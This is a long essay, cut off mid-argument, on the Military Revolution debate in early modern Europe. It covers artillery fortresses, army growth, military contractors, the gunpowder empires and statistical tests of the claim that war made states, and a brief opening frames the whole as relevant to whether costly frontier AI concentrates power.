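# Gunpowder, the Military Revolution debate, and what they suggest about AI and state power

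## Roberts and Parker: how cannon and fortresses were said to build strong states

The Military Revolution is the thesis that changes in European warfare between about 1430 and 1710 (historians dispute the dates) transformed states as well as armies. Its defenders hold that cannon, fortresses and big armies cost so much that only strong rulers could pay for them, and that raising the money made those rulers stronger still. Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are also expensive to build, so writers on AI have taken an interest in the argument to learn whether such a technology concentrates power or spreads it.

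A "stronger" state can mean internal centralization, in which a ruler gains control of force and taxes at the expense of nobles, cities and assemblies, or consolidation, in which fewer, larger states replace many small ones. Either can happen without the other: a king can knock down a rebellious duke's castle without moving a border, or conquer a neighbour but leave its nobles and their tax privileges alone. Early cannon served both purposes. The historian Geoffrey Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, observed that by 1500 every major European state owned a powerful train of artillery to use against its neighbours or its own dissident subjects. Later weapons need not have worked the same way. Good walls made a small republic harder to conquer and a rebellious city harder for its own king to punish.

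### Four changes in warfare

Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, dates four changes in land warfare: artillery that could smash down walls (1430s), fortresses that could withstand it (1520s), larger field armies (1540s), and volleys of musket fire (1590s).

Europeans had owned cannon for about a century before the first of these dates, but only around then did the guns become good enough to break walls. Medieval town walls were high and thin, and a short bombardment brought them down. Charles VII of France used his artillery to win back English possessions in France in the 1430s and 1440s. In the 1480s Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain took almost 180 siege guns against the strongholds of the Muslim kingdom of Granada. Parker gives these guns as the reason Granada fell so easily. Old castles remained useful where nobody could drag a heavy gun, but elsewhere the attacker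 had the advantage for most of a century.

Italian architects worked out the answer between about 1450 and the 1520s. They made the walls low and thick and added bastions, four-sided gun platforms that jut out from the wall. Parker (2004) explains the geometry in *The character of the Low Countries' Wars*, the introduction to a revised edition of his first book. Two sides of the bastion face the enemy. The other two stand at right angles to the main wall, so that guns there can fire along it at anyone who tries to storm it. The guns of neighbouring bastions also cover each other, which rules out an assault on the bastions themselves.

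Older books call this design the *trace italienne*. Parker used the phrase for decades but has now withdrawn it in favor of "artillery fortress", because the Belgian scholar Philippe Bragard could find no early modern writer who had used *trace italienne*. Parker could not find his own source for the phrase either. The earliest use found in a search of digitized books was from 1972, the year of Parker's first book.

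Such a fortress was expensive even before it was garrisoned. A city that wanted the full design had to pull down its old walls and build new ones, which normally took years. It also had to level the suburbs outside the walls, including the hospitals, religious houses, mills and furnaces that often stood there. Niccolò Machiavelli recommended a cheaper method to Florence, which was to turn the existing towers into bastions and pile earth behind and in front of the medieval walls. These earthworks went up quickly, but unless the builders faced them with brick or stone, the weather wore them away, in four years by some estimates from the period and in ten by others.

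Whoever wanted to capture the place bore the larger expense. Besiegers had usually breached the wall with guns or mines and sent a mass of men through the gap. This failed against bastions because the defenders' fire kept the besiegers' guns and diggers out of effective range. The besiegers had to starve the town instead. They dug a ring of earthworks facing inward, to seal the town off, and a second ring facing outward, in case an army came to relieve it. They then had to man both rings, and somebody had to feed and pay them while they waited. During the revolt of the Dutch provinces against Spain, Mons and Haarlem each held out for six months. An English observer, William Davison, reckoned in 1578 that the least of the rebel towns would take the Spanish commander half a year to capture.

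Parker's tally of the towns that Spain's Army of Flanders captured over the next twelve years supports Davison, with a qualification. Fifteen towns, all with artillery fortifications, fell only to a blockade. Another fourteen, with modern walls for at least part of their circuit, surrendered after bombardment. Maastricht, also modernized, withstood a four-month siege and two failed assaults before the Spanish stormed it. The eight other towns taken by storm had no bastions, and neither did the twenty-two that surrendered as soon as the siege guns arrived. The modern walls clearly delayed the Spanish, but thirty modernized towns still fell in those years to an army that had the resources to keep besieging them.

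The whole argument about the state depends on the third change, the growth of field armies, which both Roberts and Parker set out to explain. The fourth began in December 1594, when Count Willem Lodewijk of Nassau wrote to his cousin Maurice, who commanded the Dutch army, describing a way to keep up continuous fire with slow-loading muskets. The first rank fires together and marches to the back to reload, the second rank does the same, and by the time the last rank has fired the first is ready again. This took constant drill. In 1976 Parker thought the technique had limited practical value until soldiers had a more accurate musket that they could reload quickly. By 2022 he rated it much higher, and treated the battle of Lützen in 1632, where both sides drew up their musketeers in ranks, as the moment when the four changes came together.

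### Roberts's lecture of 1955

Michael Roberts, a specialist in Swedish history, proposed the Military Revolution thesis in January 1955, in his inaugural lecture at Queen's University Belfast. He placed the revolution between 1560 and 1660 and argued that it began with infantry drill. His argument, which Parker has summarized twice, has four steps.

The first is tactics. Maurice of Nassau, and after him King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden, replaced huge squares of pikemen with smaller units that stood in lines and fired salvos. The soldiers had to move in unison, and teaching them to do so took time and money. A government would waste that money if it sent the men home every winter, so it kept them on. Roberts thought the new tactics produced the standing army in this way.

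In the second step, armies grew very fast, tenfold in some states. In the third, strategy changed, because commanders with so many trained men could run several armies at once under one plan and seek a decisive battle without fearing that raw troops would bolt. The fourth step is the effect on the state. Larger armies cost more, destroyed more and were far harder to administer. As Pessina (2022) restates Roberts's point in *L'organizzazione militare della repubblica di Siena, 1524-1555*, governments had to find more effective ways to tax so that they could keep the growing number of soldiers under arms, and their power to coerce grew as a result. Roberts did not admire the outcome. In a passage that the historian Armstrong Starkey quotes, he wrote of "the conjoint ascendancy of financial power and applied science" as already established by 1660 "in all its malignity".

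The order of the middle steps is in some doubt. The order above follows Parker's 2022 summary, in which larger armies forced commanders to adopt new strategies. In his 1976 summary, ambitious strategies created the demand for more men, and Echevarria and Shaw (1992) also read Roberts this way. The order makes little difference for the state, which had to pay for the soldiers either way, but it does matter for explaining why armies grew. Both readings begin with the tactical reforms of two commanders, so if those reforms were not new, or came too late, something else must have caused the growth.

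### Parker's fortress

Parker attacked that weak point in 1976. He showed that other armies had already done much of what Roberts credited to Maurice and Gustavus. Italian states of the fifteenth century kept professional standing forces in small units of standard size. Spanish infantry of the 1560s served in companies of 120 to 150 men, and Spain trained its recruits in garrisons in Italy or North Africa for a year or two before sending them to the front. More damaging to Roberts, armies were already large before Maurice's reforms. Charles V, the Holy Roman Emperor, besieged Metz with 55,000 soldiers in 1552, before Maurice was born. By 1574, when Maurice was six, Spain was keeping 86,000 in its Army of Flanders.

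Parker did accept that armies had grown, and he put the increase at about tenfold between 1530 and 1710. His estimates for four states follow.

| | Spanish Monarchy | France | Dutch Republic | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1470s | 20,000 | 40,000 | – | 25,000 |
| 1550s | 150,000 | 50,000 | – | 20,000 |
| 1590s | 200,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 1630s | 300,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | – |
| 1700s | 50,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 87,000 |

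(The last Spanish figure covers Spain itself and leaves out its other territories.)

Parker argued that the pike made larger armies possible, but that armies grew because of artillery fortresses. The size of a medieval army had been limited by the number of men who could afford a knight's horse and armour. That limit disappeared in the 1470s, when Swiss pikemen destroyed the cavalry of Burgundy, because a pikeman's equipment cost little more than a week of his wages. Yet armies did not grow much until the 1530s, and Parker attributed that increase to the number of men needed to starve out a town with an artillery fortress. Roberts had thought sixteenth-century generals unimaginative because they avoided battle. Parker thought they avoided it because they understood that in Lombardy, Hungary or the Low Countries a victory in the field did not make the fortified towns surrender.

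The French figures fit this argument less well than the Spanish ones. Francis I had Italian architects build bastions all along his border with the Netherlands, but the French army grew only from 40,000 to 50,000 between the 1470s and the 1550s. John Lynn later recalculated the French numbers and found less growth than he might have expected. Parker replied that some would think the increase significant, which is fair, but it falls well short of a revolution. The French army's great expansion came in the seventeenth century, a hundred years after the bastions were built.

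Part of Parker's answer is that governments could need bigger armies than they were able to support. After the 1530s armies stopped growing for about four decades, because no government could mobilize, pay and supply more men than it already had. The argument then moves from fortresses to the state, and some of its steps are stronger than others.

To fund their wars, governments raised duties on consumer goods and levies on land and capital, but none could pay for a long war out of the current year's taxes. They had to save beforehand or borrow against future revenue. Philip II of Spain borrowed up to ten years of revenue in advance and treated his lenders brutally to hold interest to 7 percent or less, yet he still left troops unpaid for months and sometimes years, so they regularly mutinied. The Dutch did far better, spending an average of 13 million florins a year on their war with Spain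 in the 1620s and 19 million in the 1640s without one mutiny or financial crisis. In an emergency they could raise a million florins in two days at 3 percent, because Amsterdam was rich and the government always repaid on time. This part of Parker's evidence is very persuasive on state capacity, a government's ability to collect taxes and carry out its decisions. But it counts against the claim that war strengthened royal power, because the states that paid for war best were ones in which assemblies had a large say. The Dutch state was a republic, and when England copied its methods after 1689, Parliament guaranteed the government's loans.

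Large armies also needed officials to supply them. An army of 50,000 on the march needed 50,000 loaves a day and the ovens to bake them, as well as carts, horses, tents and passable roads. Parker noticed that the main waves of administrative reform in western Europe, in the 1530s, the 1580s and the late seventeenth century, coincided with the main phases of army growth. His wording leaves the direction of causation open: a bureaucracy was necessary both to create larger armies and to control them. If it was necessary to create them, some administrative strength had to exist before the armies grew, a point critics of the thesis have emphasized.

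The last step in the argument is the state's control over its soldiers. For a time, the growth of armies shifted that control to private contractors. Some 300 of them were raising troops in Germany between 1631 and 1634, and the largest, Albrecht von Wallenstein, supplied whole armies. War departments later replaced the contractors and dealt with each soldier directly. Parker concluded that the growth of armies had increased the state's authority, partly at the citizen's expense, and had helped cause the many revolts of the seventeenth century.

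Guns therefore account for rather little of the cost. Mershon Center's *Revising "The Military Revolution"*, a description of Parker's current project, credits bronze artillery with a shift from labour-intensive to capital-intensive warfare. Fortresses had the opposite effect. Their walls were a fixed cost that the defender had to pay before they were of any use, but wages and bread drained the attackers' treasuries for as long as the war lasted.

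Parker enlarged the argument in his book *The Military Revolution* (1988). As Pessina summarizes it, better firearms, modern fortifications and bigger armies allowed governments both to conquer new territory and to control their own subjects more closely. Parker also used the thesis to explain how Europeans went from claiming less than a tenth of the world's habitable land in 1500 to about a third by 1775. Some recent work supports the European part of the argument. In *Technological Innovation and Search for Consensus*, Rabà finds that the wars between the Habsburg and Valois monarchies for Italy confirm Parker's thesis, but also that rulers exchanged favours and services with local elites, which suggests they had not fully subdued them.

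Parker has long promised a thoroughly revised edition of the book. He gave its date as 2014 on an older copy of his Ohio State University page, 2023 in a 2022 essay, and 2025 on his current university page, *Geoffrey Parker*. There is no sign that it has come out, and his literary agency, Greene & Heaton, lists only the 1996 edition on its page for *The Military Revolution*.

### Siena and Antwerp

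Siena, a second-rank Tuscan republic, is the stock example of a state ruined by fortification. In 1553, under threat from Charles V and Florence, it began a large programme of new walls. In Parker's telling, labour, money and materials were so scarce that the walls were only half finished when the enemy invaded in 1554. By then the republic had spent so much on them that it could not raise an army to relieve its fortresses, or even hire ships to supply the ones on the coast. It surrendered in April 1555, and Florence later annexed it.

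The story is a little too neat, because Siena did have a field army in 1554, commanded by Piero Strozzi, a Florentine exile in French service. History of War's *Battle of Marciano, 2 August 1554*, describes how the besiegers' general caught this army during a retreat and destroyed it. He could then put all his strength into the siege. Even so, the city held out until the following spring, and Welsh, in *The cruel siege of Siena*, stresses that it fell to terror and hunger after artillery had failed. History of War's *Siege of Siena, January 1553- April 1555*, reports that in February 1555 the French commander inside the walls drove out 4,400 people to save food, and that half of them were dead eight days later.

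So Siena's defences did roughly what an artillery fortress was meant to do, but the republic had no second army after it lost the first. Parrott, in *The Utility of Fortifications in Early Modern Europe*, argues that a fortress could generally succeed only together with a field army able to relieve it, and that rulers of lesser states ignored this, building walls for show and dynastic prestige without taking on the unsustainable cost of the troops. In this version cost still helps explain defeat, but it is the cost of soldiers rather than of walls. The example of Siena also rested on little research. Pessina cites a 1977 article by J. Hook for the claim that fortification helped to bring down the republic, and adds that nobody had made a full study of Siena's military organization in its last decades. Historians had mostly repeated a low opinion of it that dates from the nineteenth century.

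Antwerp, then the largest city in the Netherlands, had far more money than Siena. Its ruler, Charles V, had the engineer Donato di Boni design a new circuit with nine bastions, which was built between 1542 and 1553, according to the City of Antwerp. The city went into debt for it, and military works burdened its finances more than anything else it built that century. Antwerp did not collapse as Siena did, but it was already part of a monarchy, so we can't tell from its debts whether small states could survive on their own. They do show that a fortress could strain even one of the richest cities in Europe.

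The two cases make the cost argument believable. Siena is a case of consolidation: a larger neighbour absorbed a small republic, but this does not show whether any ruler gained power over his own nobles or assemblies. Antwerp comes nearer to internal centralization, since the emperor wanted the walls and the citizens carried the debt, but a city in debt has not necessarily lost its liberties. Both cases are famous because the expense was painful, so they are poor guides to what usually happened. The Dutch Republic is a counterexample to consolidation. Twelve towns in the Netherlands already had full artillery fortifications when the revolt began, and a handful of small provinces, defended by walls like these, wore down the richest monarchy in Europe and became a new state. Finding out whether Siena or the Dutch were the exception would require comparing many states, including small ones that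 fortified and survived and others that fell without having built anything. Scholars have since tested the cost argument statistically.

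## Black, Rogers and the gunpowder empires: whether strong states came first

If only strong rulers could pay for siege guns and long blockades, those rulers must have got their strength from something else first. Parker allowed for that possibility, but other historians go much further and argue that the thesis reverses cause and effect.

### Black's reversal

The most persistent of these critics is the British historian Jeremy Black. In *A Military Revolution?* (1991), he doubted that a revolution took place between 1560 and 1660 and thought the next hundred years had a better claim to the name. In a passage that Parker quotes, he called Roberts's century one of "limited change between two periods of greater importance", the first of which was medieval. According to *Military Revolution and the Thirty Years War 1618–1648*, Black placed the real revolution between 1660 and 1760, when armies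 kept growing, tactics and training became more uniform, and military cooperation between rulers and nobles became permanent.

Black's view of causation matters more here than his dates. He thought it made more sense to treat military strength as a result of domestic stability, whereas historians had usually treated it as a cause. His idea is plausible, since a king on good terms with his nobles could expect them to serve as officers in his regiments and let his tax collectors work.

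Parker's own estimates of army size give Black some support on timing. More than two-thirds of the French army's growth between the 1470s and the 1700s came after the 1630s, and the Dutch army doubled in the same decades. *Forging the Western army in seventeenth-century France* (Lynn, 2015) also describes the French as leading military change in the second half of that century. Spain is the exception, because its forces had already grown fifteenfold by the 1630s.

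These dates cannot show which came first, the army or the capable government. The Dutch and English cases fit Black's view best, because lenders trusted both governments before they raised their largest armies. Spain is harder to place, because Philip II's unpaid troops suggest that a government could recruit men without being very capable. If I. A. A. Thompson is right, war did not make the Spanish government capable either. In *The Military Revolution Debate*, a review of a 1995 essay collection, Dana Cushing reports Thompson's argument that Spain fought from 1500 to 1650 without undergoing a military revolution. Cities and lords paid for the fortifications, and much of the crown's extra expense came from dividing the infantry into small units, each with its own salaried officers.

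The revolts that Parker blamed partly on the growth of armies count against the idea that war strengthened rulers, at least in the short run, and fit well with Black's view that rulers needed cooperation first. In the 1995 collection, Parker moved some way towards his critics, suggesting that war and society might have developed together like the two strands of a DNA molecule, with neither simply causing the other. This is probably right, but much weaker than Roberts's claim. On this view, war could have enlarged the states that were already capable and ruined others, such as Siena.

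Black has since rejected the whole concept. In the introduction to *Global Military Transformations*, a collection of essays on warfare around the world, Black (2023) called it a "facile application of modernity and modernisation to military history" and denied that there was any common pattern to explain.

### Rogers's successive revolutions

Clifford Rogers, an American military historian, agreed that Roberts had started too late but thought Black seriously underestimated the sixteenth century. In *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, Rogers (1993) proposed several revolutions instead of one. He defined a revolution as a rapid reversal within a human lifetime and counted four in land warfare. Common infantry displaced knights in the 1330s and 1340s. Cannon overcame walls in the 1420s and 1430s, and artillery fortresses overcame cannon a century later. The drill, administration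 and army growth that Roberts had described came last.

Infantry cost far less to equip than knights, which let armies recruit from far more of the population. In the mid-thirteenth century a knight's equipment, including a warhorse, a riding horse and a packhorse, cost about £32, or over ten years' wages for a foot archer. In the early fifteenth century an archer could buy a bow, arrows, a sword, a helmet and body armour for £1 6s 8d, and a crossbowman could manage on 15s 4d. The prices are about 150 years apart, so the comparison is rough. At Courtrai in 1302 the county of Flanders mustered a larger army than the whole kingdom of France, and won. Rogers attributes that victory partly to swampy ground. He dates the real shift towards infantry to Laupen (1339), where Swiss infantry beat a larger army, and Crécy (1346), where English archers and dismounted knights did the same.

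Rogers believes that commoners gained politically because they had become dangerous. The first recorded meeting of the House of Commons apart from the Lords was in 1341, soon after a run of victories by English archers. By 1351 Parliament controlled indirect as well as direct taxes. The rebels of 1381, many of whom carried longbows, got the poll tax abolished. Rogers concedes that English kings also needed the Commons' money for a long war, and that need alone could explain much of Parliament's rise. His French example is better evidence. Charles VI gave up a plan to train all his subjects with the bow because he realized that the archers, if they gathered together, would be more powerful than the princes and nobles.

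Siege cannon had the opposite effect, although they were not expensive at first. In 1353 a small gun cost 13s 4d, a fifth of the price of a springald, an older engine that shot bolts. Such a gun could not break a wall. Between 1400 and 1430 gunsmiths lengthened the barrels of large guns from about the width of the ball to three times its width or more, so the shot flew faster and straighter. Powder makers learned to mix gunpowder wet and dry it into grains, which burned more quickly. A better way of refining iron helped cut the price of a gun by about a third, but rulers wanted many more guns and much bigger ones. By 1442 the French government was spending over twice as much on artillery as on bows, lances and other traditional arms. The town of Harfleur, which had resisted the English for more than three months in 1440, surrendered to French guns after seventeen days in 1449.

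In Rogers's account, the result was a self-reinforcing cycle. A large state could afford a siege train, which it used to subdue its own outlying provinces or take land from weaker neighbours. It then taxed those territories and bought more guns. Rogers cites an estimate that the tax revenue of western European central governments doubled per head, in real terms, between 1450 and 1500. In these decades the French crown asserted its control over Normandy, Aquitaine and Brittany, and Spain conquered Granada. Internal centralization and consolidation went together in this period, which supports the thesis better than any other. But the cycle begins with governments that were already large and rich enough to buy the guns. It explains how strong states pulled ahead better than it explains how they became strong, so Rogers and Black disagree less on this point than they appear to.

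Rogers thinks the cycle may have lasted only until the artillery fortress restored the advantage to the defender. In the 1995 collection, Thomas Arnold described how the Gonzaga, the ruling family of Mantua, used modern fortification to hold off more powerful neighbours. Their case is a useful contrast to the republic of Siena, but neither proves much on its own.

Rogers borrowed a theory from biology to describe the whole sequence. In 1972 Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge proposed that species evolve in short bursts separated by long periods of little change, a pattern they named punctuated equilibrium. Rogers thought weapons developed similarly, except that they kept improving slowly between bursts. Cannon, for example, improved gradually for a century and then transformed sieges within about twenty years. Cushing finds the scheme less tidy than it looks because artillery changes twice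 in it and administration changes throughout.

Parker adopted Rogers's model in 2022, partly to answer the complaint that no revolution lasts three centuries. He added a test that Macgregor Knox and Williamson Murray had devised for the First World War, based on whether a commander from one period could have understood a battle in another. Parker thinks the generals of the mid-sixteenth century would have been bewildered by Lützen in 1632, while the generals at Lützen could have understood the Western Front of 1914 with little difficulty. This test places the sharpest break in the middle of the century that Black considered relatively uneventful.

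It is a reasonable test of tactics, but it has nothing to do with taxes or nobles. Adopting Rogers's model also creates a problem for Parker, because if bows, cannon and bastions each favoured someone different, they cannot all have strengthened kings. Parker appears to care less about that claim than he once did. He now reduces his 1988 book to four assertions about how warfare changed and which powers it allowed to dominate others, and none of them concerns a ruler's power over his own subjects.

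### Who raised the armies

John Lynn tested Parker's explanation of army growth against the French case. He divided siege warfare into seven variables, including the geometry of the bastions, the length of the besiegers' lines, the size of the forces on each side, and the siege's duration and casualties. He accepted that French armies had grown dramatically, even after discounting soldiers who existed only on paper. But as Cushing reports, he concluded that economics, politics and strategy explained the growth better than fortresses did.

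Simon Adams made a related objection. He thought the extra men were in garrisons, because the religious conflicts of the Reformation had turned armies into forces of occupation. Parker agreed that garrisons had absorbed many soldiers, but replied that artillery fortresses required large ones. His reply preserves the link between fortresses and army size, but fortresses then explain less of the growth. A king who garrisoned a town because he doubted its loyalty had a political reason to do so, and would have needed many of those troops whatever kind of walls it had.

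David Parrott's objection is more serious for any claim about the state. In *The Business of War*, he shows that rulers handed much of their warfare over to private contractors between about 1560 and 1660, the century Roberts chose. These contractors recruited and fed soldiers, made weapons, built warships and fortresses, and manned garrisons. Parrott regards armies raised and run entirely by the state as an anomaly in European history that lasted from roughly 1760 to 1960.

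Rulers had long hired soldiers. Parrott (2013), in *¿Revolución militar o devolución militar?*, notes that Swiss and German mercenaries made up as much as 70 percent of some French armies in the sixteenth century. Their captains took a large sum in advance for what everyone expected to be a short war. From the late 1560s, wars began to last for years or decades, and colonels began to put their own and borrowed money into raising and equipping regiments. They recovered it over several years from plunder and from taxes they levied in the war zone. They could often borrow on better terms than the ruler they served. When the Emperor dismissed Wallenstein in 1630, many of the regiments disbanded, but the following year the same colonels offered to raise them again.

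Cost had a different effect here from the one Roberts and Parker described. In the Cambridge University Press interview *David Parrott on 'The Business of War'* (2012), Parrott points out that dockyards, cannon foundries and munitions works needed heavy investment, so rulers who expected short wars preferred to leave it to contractors. As wars grew longer, rulers could no longer afford the troops either, and had to give up a good deal of control in exchange for private money.

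Parrott denies that war created the centralized, bureaucratic state, but he does not think relying on contractors made states weak. Contractors let governments wage wars that they had too few officials to organize themselves, and he blames France's poor military performance before 1660 on its reluctance to let French subjects run armies in this way. Neil Younger (2013), reviewing the book, objects that contractors still fought for a ruler's benefit and usually at a ruler's expense, so the state's reach was growing no matter who owned the regiments. He doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between public and private in this period. He also remarks that the contractors' armies, however efficient, settled little in thirty years of fighting.

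Younger's point holds for state capacity, but who owned the armies is a separate question. In the Thirty Years War, private investors owned many regiments, and a ruler who wanted an army had to bargain with them. Governments took more direct control of regiments and navies only in the later seventeenth century, which again fits Black's dates better than Roberts's.

### The gunpowder empires

Two historians at Chicago extended to Asia the idea that cannon strengthened kings. Marshall Hodgson, in *The Venture of Islam* (1974), argued that artillery was costly and made stone fortresses hard to hold, which gave an organized central government an advantage over local garrisons. He thought this helped to explain the strength of three Muslim empires: the Ottoman in Anatolia and the Balkans, the Safavid in Iran, and the Mughal in India. William McNeill argued more broadly that a ruler who monopolized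 the new artillery could unite a large territory, as happened in these empires and in Russia. No ruler in western Europe ever gained such a monopoly, so many rival states survived.

The thesis is weaker if the conquests came before the guns, or if the armies did not depend much on them. Rohan D'Souza considers the label "gunpowder empires" misplaced for all three empires in *Crisis before the Fall* (2002), an essay he calls somewhat speculative. Their armies were built around heavy cavalry, with guns as a supplement. Many of the large guns had a range of only 200 or 300 metres and fired once every half hour. A skilled mounted archer could shoot faster and further than a man with a musket.

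Cavalry also held these states together politically. An Ottoman cavalryman received the right to collect the taxes of a village or district, and in return he kept a horse and weapons and came when the sultan called. The Safavids and Mughals had similar systems. Only the central government could grant such rights, and only for a limited time, so a ruler controlled his soldiers by controlling the revenue from land and did not need gunpowder to do it.

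The Ottomans still have the strongest claim to be called a gunpowder empire. Their dynasty dates from about 1300, and they had conquered much of Anatolia and the Balkans before cannon could reliably break a wall. The sultans had also created the janissaries, a standing infantry of slave soldiers who at first fought with bows. Conquest and considerable autocratic rule therefore came first. But great guns helped Mehmed II take Constantinople in 1453, and the janissaries later became expert musketeers. Parker quotes an Ottoman chronicle that describes them firing in three ranks by turns in 1595, at almost the same time as the Dutch were learning to do it. The Ottoman army came to rely on firearms more than D'Souza's general picture suggests.

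The Safavids fit the thesis worst. They took power in 1501, and Ottoman guns helped to defeat them at Chaldiran in 1514. By D'Souza's account, they had a small artillery corps by 1516, but they used it little. Far Outliers' *Safavid Persia as "Gunpowder Empire"* quotes the historian Michael Axworthy's explanation. Iran had rough terrain, poor roads and no navigable rivers, so heavy guns were very hard to move. Most of its cities had no walls, or old and crumbling ones. Hodgson's mechanism depends on the king's cannon defeating local lords who shelter behind stone walls, but over much of Iran few walls were strong enough to require cannon. Axworthy concludes that the Persians added guns to their old way of fighting without changing it.

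The Mughals took power in India in 1526, when guns were already familiar there. The historian Iqtidar Alam Khan, quoted by Indian History Collective, describes the wide use of primitive gunpowder artillery in India at an early date, and his book *Gunpowder and Firearms* has a chapter on Indian artillery in the fifteenth century. Cannon alone therefore cannot have set the Mughals apart from the rulers they defeated. A more recent chapter, *Was Mughal Warfare Early Modern?*, criticizes historians for focusing on gunpowder in India largely because it mattered so much in Europe.

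Khan partly accepts Hodgson's idea. He thinks firearms often helped to concentrate power, but he gives much of the credit to the musket. Bagchee's *Gunpowder and Firearms*, a bookseller's description of his work, summarizes his view that muskets were particularly useful to the Mughal centre in controlling the empire's internal resources. This argument about internal centralization does not depend on the cost of siege guns. Khan also argues that Mughal artillery grew increasingly obsolete from the middle of the seventeenth century, and he points to its failure in 1652–3 at Qandahar, a fortress held by the Safavids, who were themselves indifferent to cannon.

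Khan finds that muskets spread beyond the government to peasant communities, and he connects this with the growing militancy of parts of the rural population and the empire's later decline. The connection is hard to prove, since villagers may have armed themselves because Mughal authority was already failing. Either way, McNeill's argument requires the ruler to keep the new weapons to himself. The Mughals might have hoped to do that with heavy siege guns, which few of their subjects could have bought or moved, but they could not do it with muskets.

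## What the statistical studies found about costly war and centralization

Historians on both sides of the debate argue mostly from chosen cases, and cases such as Siena and the Dutch Republic point in opposite directions. Economists and political scientists have tried to improve on this by counting battles, walls, borders and tax reforms across Europe. Most of them start from the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war". *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) divides Tilly's argument into two parts. The first is that the cost of war centralized states internally, by forcing rulers to take more from their subjects and rely less on local elites to collect it. The second is that expensive warfare consolidated Europe into fewer states, because it favoured large states, which absorbed small ones. Tilly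 estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

Tilly's thesis is about war in general. Medieval kings fought constantly without building strong states, so if he is right, something must have changed around 1500. Gunpowder is one candidate, but a study can show that war built states without showing whether cannon played a part.

### When money wins wars

Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, think the change was that money began to decide wars. In their model, local lords run a country's districts and keep the taxes. To tax a district himself, the ruler must buy off or crush its lord. He begins with the lords who will resist least, so each further district costs him more than the last, and the cost rises faster in a divided country. If he then has to fight a neighbour, both rulers spend their current revenue on the war, and the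 winner takes both countries' future revenue.

If the two armies are the same size, the first ruler's chance of winning is

p = R₁^λ / (R₁^λ + R₂^λ)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two revenues and λ (lambda) is the importance of money. When λ is zero, revenue makes no difference and each side wins half the time. Suppose one ruler has a revenue of 3 and the other a revenue of 1. The winner will have 4, so each ruler can expect 4 multiplied by his chance of winning, if we ignore the damage done by the war.

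| λ | Rich ruler's chance of winning | Rich ruler expects (has 3) | Poor ruler expects (has 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 |

When money has little effect on who wins a war, a rich ruler can expect to end up worse off by fighting, and a poor one has good reason to attack. Raising more taxes then mainly makes a ruler a better target. When money has a large effect, the rich ruler gains from war and the poor one should avoid it.

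The threat of war can therefore weaken states. Gennaioli and Voth show that when two countries are equally united, the threat leads rulers to build less capacity to tax whenever λ is 1 or less. If war is certain and λ is exactly 1, both rulers build up half as much revenue as they would in peace. This would explain why frequent medieval wars did little to develop government.

For higher values of λ the equations become hard to solve, so Gennaioli and Voth switch to a simplified version in which the chance of winning rises linearly with revenue. In the middle range of λ in this version, the threat of war makes the united country build more than it would in peace and the divided country build less, because the divided country's ruler expects to lose whatever he raises. If money matters even more, both build. Gennaioli and Voth also make the stronger claim that divided countries cut their revenue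 as money becomes more important, which requires the extra assumption that divided countries are worse at fighting as well as harder to tax.

The model is largely consistent with Black's view that strong government came first, because a country's unity exists before the war and determines whether the country benefits from it. But in the model, costly war then widens the gap between united and divided countries, an effect that Black's argument does not require.

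The revenue gap between states certainly widened. Gennaioli and Voth measure tax pressure as annual revenue per head divided by a day's urban wage. Between 1500 and 1780, it rose from 1.5 to 15.5 days' wages per person in England and fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth of it in 1780.

To test whether money had come to matter more, they collected 374 battles fought in Europe between 1500 and 1780 and used 257 of them in their main estimates. Over the whole period, a typical increase in the richer side's revenue advantage (one standard deviation) raised its chance of winning from 54.5 to 62.8 percent. Differences in population had no consistent effect. They then split the battles at 1650. Richer powers won less than half the time before then, and a bigger revenue advantage did not help them. After 1650, richer powers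 won more often, and their chance of winning rose with their advantage.

I would not put much weight on that split, if the question is whether money really became more important.

The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 before 1650 and 0.62 after, but the earlier estimate is based on only 38 battles and is so uncertain that the true effect could have been as large as the later one. Gennaioli and Voth call the later effect "highly significant", but it is significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest of the usual thresholds, where chance alone would produce a false positive one time in ten. When they leave out battles that involved allies, the earlier estimate is larger than the later one, though it is based on only 22 battles.

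Gennaioli and Voth's evidence on divided countries matches the model's prediction. They rate a country as divided if it covers a large area, contains several ethnic groups and occupies land that many separate states had held in 1300. After 1650, tax pressure fell in a third of the fifty-year periods observed for divided countries, compared with an eighth for united ones. The sample is again small, with 53 observations in the main regressions, and they present the results as a check that the data fit the theory, without claiming to have identified a cause.

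These findings don't isolate the effect of gunpowder, because money could have become more important through drill, navies or longer wars. The list of battles also leaves out sieges, where cannon and fortresses mattered most. Gennaioli and Voth quote Roger Boyle, an English soldier of the 1670s, who expected "20 sieges for one battell".

### Walls, and allies who would not pay

Mangini and Petroff (2022), in their draft paper *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, deal much more directly with the weapons. They argue that free-riding kept cities that could not afford artillery fortifications from forming alliances to share the expense. A fortified city on the border also protects the cities behind it, even if they pay nothing. The border city has little reason to build for anyone's safety but its own, and a rich city in the interior may prefer to spend its money on its own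 walls. A state can tax all of them and build where the walls are most useful.

The Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities, gave up territory it had won from Denmark because no member would bear the cost of defending it. In the Dutch Republic, Delft stopped its rival The Hague from fortifying, and proposed burning it down when the Spanish threatened. The Dutch case is mixed evidence, though, since the republic survived despite such quarrels.

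For their tests, Mangini and Petroff combined maps of changing borders with a historical map of 6,378 fortified cities in Central Europe, which gives the type and rough date of each city's walls.

They looked first at where cities built walls. Relative to their distance from the centre of the state, walls begun after 1450 were about a third as far from a border as earlier ones. Part of this difference may come from the method, which uses each city's shortest distance to a border over a long period in which borders moved a great deal. But among the later walls, those with full bastions were also closer to borders than those with simpler bulwarks, and that comparison does not have the same problem.

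The next test divided the map into squares roughly 55 kilometres across and measured consolidation by the length of border that disappeared from each. Squares that acquired artillery fortifications lost no more border than the others until 1600, but substantially more after that.

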